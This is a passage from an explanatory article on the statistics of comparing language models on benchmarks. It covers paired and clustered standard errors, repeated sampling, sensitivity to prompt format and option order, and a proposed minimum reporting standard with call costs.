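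SE = √((a + b − (b − a)²) / n) = √((0.12 − 0.0004) / 1,000) = 1.1 points

Pairing nearly halves the error, but the interval, now −0.1 to 4.1 points, still includes zero, so the two-point gap is not conclusive. Correcting for chance would not change this conclusion.

Someone with only the published scores can't pair the items but can use a rule of thumb. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found, across many pairs of models, that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. Here that gives 1.4 points, which is a slightly conservative estimate.

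Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a given gap. If two models disagree on 12% of items, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points requires about 2,350 items, and a gap of 3 points requires about 1,050. In an example, Miller calculates 969 items for a 3-point gap, and recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. The calculation contains an error, since the correlation it assumes between the models implies about 730 items, but it also leaves out randomness in the answers, which would raise the number. It is therefore sensible to treat 1,000 items as a rough target rather than a strict threshold.

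These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which needs a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals usually understate the uncertainty badly on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Suppose that on a 100-item test, B gets every item right that A does, plus five more. The formula gives an interval of 0.7 to 9.3 points for B's lead, which excludes zero. An exact calculation is safer on small tests. If each disagreement were a coin toss, all five would favour the same model 6% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

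### Related items and repeated answers

The formula for the paired error assumes that the items are independent. Questions about the same passage are not, because a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller's remedy is to add up the differences within each group, or cluster, before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √(Σ over clusters of (Σ over items in the cluster of (d − d̄))²)

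Here d is the difference on one item and d̄ is the average difference. If the 1,000 items came in 250 groups of four and d were the same for every item in a group, the test would be only as precise as one with 250 independent items, and the standard error would double to 2.2 points. If the differences within groups were unrelated, the standard error would stay at about 1.1 points.

Miller found that correcting for related questions raised the standard error of a single model's score from 0.46 to 0.51 points on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test, but from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, which asks many more questions per passage. On MGSM, where the same problems appear in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. Translating a test into ten languages therefore produces less than ten times as much independent evidence.

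Asking 1,000 items with the answer options in four different orders produces 4,000 answers, but the test still has only 1,000 items. The tester should average the four results for each item before calculating the error.

Repeated answers do help when a model's output is random. If the model answers each item R times, the variance of its score is

(variance between items + average variance within an item / R) / n

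In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Sampling two answers per item instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. The most that repeated sampling can cut it is two thirds. When the model answers without reasoning, a tester can get this full reduction in one pass by recording the probability the model gives to the correct label instead of sampling an answer.

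Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness, even though it takes less compute than repeating runs. In a two-option version of the same example, a model at temperature 0 always gives its likelier answer, and the variance between items triples. The total variance of a single run stays the same, but repeating the run can no longer reduce it.

Which of these errors matters depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is what most people who read a benchmark score want to know. Uncertainty about the benchmark accuracy comes only from randomness in the answers, while uncertainty about the wider accuracy also comes from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing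 significantly in general.

### What the standard error omits

The tester also chose a prompt format, an order for the options and a language. The paired error of 1.1 points estimates how much the gap between the models might vary with other items under the same choices. If the format favours B by 2 points, adding more items in that format will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the 2-point bias.

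If the tester shuffles the options separately for each item and spreads the correct answers evenly over the labels, most of the chance effect of option order averages out over many items. The effect of a format or language does not average out, because it applies to every item.

An early study, *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024), ranked 11 models on MMLU and found that changes to the test could move a model by up to eight positions. The changes included replacing the letters with unusual symbols, placing every correct answer at B, and using cloze scoring. The last two are substantial changes, given their effect on some models. When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options on three subjects, five of the 11 models changed rank, and Yi-6B fell from third to ninth. Those subjects have only about 300 items, so sampling noise probably contributed. The models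 are obsolete, and other edits hardly affected the ranking, but the study helped establish that a leaderboard position depends partly on the tester's choices.

### Splitting the variance by source

Generalizability theory, developed for human exams, repeats a test under several acceptable conditions to separate their effects on scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that some effects shift all scores equally and others change the models' ranking. A format that lowers both models' scores by 5 points doesn't affect the comparison, so the tester should analyse the difference between the scores rather than each score separately.

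Suppose the tester runs A and B in three formats and four orders. The table gives B's lead in points, with invented figures, and the top left cell is the original test:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Format 2 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Format 3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

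Subtracting the format and order effects from each cell leaves a remainder with a variance of 0.40. The format means have a variance of 2.79, but each averages four cells, so 0.40/4 of that is leftover noise and 2.69 belongs to format. The same calculation gives 0.31 for order. The variance from the choice of items is the square of the paired error, or about 1.20. With F formats, O orders and S combinations of the two, the variance of the average gap is approximately

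1.20 × (1,000/n) + 2.69/F + 0.31/O + 0.40/S

The sum is slightly too high, because the paired error already contains some of the changes in individual answers. It still shows what each design would achieve:

| Design | Answers per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one format, one order | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 items, one format, one order | 10,000 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 items, one format, four orders | 4,000 | 2.0 |
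| 1,000 items, three formats, each in a different order | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 items, three formats, each in all four orders | 12,000 | 1.5 |

Adding two more formats helps a lot here, while using ten times as many items barely helps. Giving each format its own order works almost as well as running every combination and takes a quarter of the runs. But the estimate of 2.69 is based on only three formats, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

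*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same limit for tests that language models grade. If certain judges favour certain systems, the resulting error shrinks only with more judges, not with more items.

The largest source of variance differs among real tests. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributed about 80% of the variance in average scores on 200 MMLU items to the items and 2.7% to prompt wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Brittlebench*. The typos, stray quotation marks, paraphrases and other edits they introduced into the questions accounted for about half of the variance in most open models' results and over a quarter for two commercial models.

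Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers, while Messing split the variance of an average over few items. Changes in single answers often offset each other, because a right answer turns wrong on one item and a wrong answer turns right on another. If these changes are unrelated, half of the answer variance of a model that scores 70% adds only about 0.3 points of error on a test of 10,000 items. In an average over few items, the choice of items is bound to account for much of the variance. On a much larger test, any effect of wording that all items share would make up a larger part of the variance.

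A single edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of Romanou and colleagues' comparisons. That figure counts any swap between adjacent models, and some of the edits introduced typos or removed words, which damages a question in a way that changing a label does not. The result is good evidence that close rankings are fragile, but it overstates how much a careful tester's choice of format would change a ranking.

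A prompt format that prevents answers from being read correctly can affect scores more than any other factor. One of Messing's prompts didn't tell models to answer with a letter, and the output limit cut off many responses. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded this prompt. Testers should check the share of valid answers for each format before averaging over formats.

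Testers should usually report results for each language separately. An average over English and Wolof doesn't show how well a model performs for users of either language. Testers should average over languages only when their claim is about performance across all of them.

### When the models differ in size

A small model often changes more of its answers when the options are reordered, so it must be tested with more option orders to get an equally precise score. A large model may be so accurate that it and the model it is compared with disagree on only a handful of items, in which case the comparison needs the exact calculation or harder items. But size does not reliably predict how stable a model is. On six multiple-choice tests, Romanou and colleagues' most harmful edits of each type lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 11.5 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 4.2, but Qwen 8B lost more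 than Qwen 4B. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.1.

Format is harder to settle. Giving each model its better format, as *OLMES* does, is fair to small models that can't yet use letters, but the models are then no longer taking the same test. Messing requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same answer format and scoring method for this reason. Some invented scores show the difficulty:

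| | Letters (%) | Cloze (%) | Better format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 72 | 60 | 72 |
| Small model | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Gap (points) | 42 | 10 | 22 |

The 22-point gap partly reflects the difference in format, but it is still useful for practical decisions, such as which model to deploy when the user can choose the prompt. To support a claim about knowledge, the tester should report all four scores. If the large model leads in both formats, the ranking is clear but the size of the lead is uncertain. If each model leads in one format, neither format alone supports a ranking.

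Picking each model's best score also favours the model tested in more formats. If a model's score varies between formats with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of two scores will typically be about 0.8 points above the model's average, and the best of ten about 2.3. The tester should try the same formats on both models and choose each model's format using questions that don't count towards the final score.

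### How many orders are enough

Testing all 24 orders of four options is expensive, and five options have 120. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, tested which cheaper measure best predicts the flip rate over all orders. They calculated the full flip rate for ten models on 17 tasks, then calculated each measure on a few orders and compared the two using R², the share of variation that the measure explains:

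| Measure | Original and reverse order | Two random orders | K rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Right in every order tested | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Average accuracy | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the correct label | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The flip rate over K rotations predicts best, partly because the rotations are among the orders it has to predict. Two random orders are a poor substitute, perhaps because they can leave some options in the same place. Goliakova and colleagues also required a good measure to track accuracy in the original order. Counting a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation did best on the two criteria combined. They present this metric as new, but circular evaluation of image models already used it.

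With only the original order, the probability of the correct label was the best predictor of flipped answers. It was hardly better than average accuracy, though, so it mostly reflects that weaker models flip more. Goliakova and colleagues tested ten models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and read their answers from label probabilities, so the figures may not hold for large models that reason.

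The flip rate also limits how much rotation can change the gap between two models. Ok and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy under any two rotations differs by at most its flip rate. If B's lead is larger than the sum of the two models' flip rates, no rotation can reverse it. A lead of 2 points will rarely exceed that sum, but one of 30 points often will.

### A reporting standard and its cost

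Testers have no settled standard to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on a draft until the end of March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The evidence on order, format and readout supports the following minimum, with costs for 1,000 four-option items in the letter format:

| What to report | Calls per model |
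|---|---|
| Option count, accuracy and chance-corrected score | 1,000 |
| Readout, and share of answers with no valid option | None extra |
| Paired interval for the gap, clustered if items are related | None extra |
| Number of orders (here four rotations), accuracy in each, and flip rate | 3,000 |
| Repeat of one order on 200 items, if the answers are random | 200 |
| Accuracy in two other formats, each in a different order | 2,000 |
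| Open answers to 200 items that make sense without options | 200, plus 200 to grade them |

This comes to 6,600 calls instead of 1,000. Cloze scoring costs four times as much as letter scoring, and written reasoning can make each call far more expensive. The repeat run shows how much of the flip rate comes from random answers. The open answers test whether one model still leads when both have to produce the answer, but 200 items can reveal only a large change. If only one of the two models is right on a fifth of those items, the standard error of the gap is about 3 points.

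A comparison should report each model's mean score and the spread of its scores separately. Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, proposed combining them in a "Sharpe score", which accounts for how much a model's results vary across 8 to 18 instruction templates. A single figure is convenient for a leaderboard, but readers can't tell from it whether a model lost points because its results varied between templates or because it was often wrong.

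When the budget is small, identical repeats should be the first thing cut, apart from the short check on randomness. On MMLU, Messing found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls on new items first and on other prompts once those ran out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds more value in repeats, because random variation in the answers often exceeds item variation in paired comparisons. The two findings are compatible because repeats are useful mainly when no unused items remain. Even then, repeating an item in another order or format is better, because it averages over the tester's choices as well as the randomness.

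The tester can next limit the rotations to 250 random items, which takes 750 extra calls instead of 3,000 and still measures a flip rate of 20% to within about 5 points. The tester can also use one alternative format in reverse order instead of two, but then can't tell whether a change in the gap comes from the format or the order. If the claim is only about choosing from a list, the tester can skip the open-answer check.

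Every comparison should include the option count, the readout and the paired interval, since they require no extra model calls. With 1,000 calls per model, a tester can still shuffle each item's options once, use the same shuffled items for both models and publish the item-level results so that others can pair them with results for new models. The claim should then name the format and language, because it is unknown from these results whether the gap between the models would remain if either changed.
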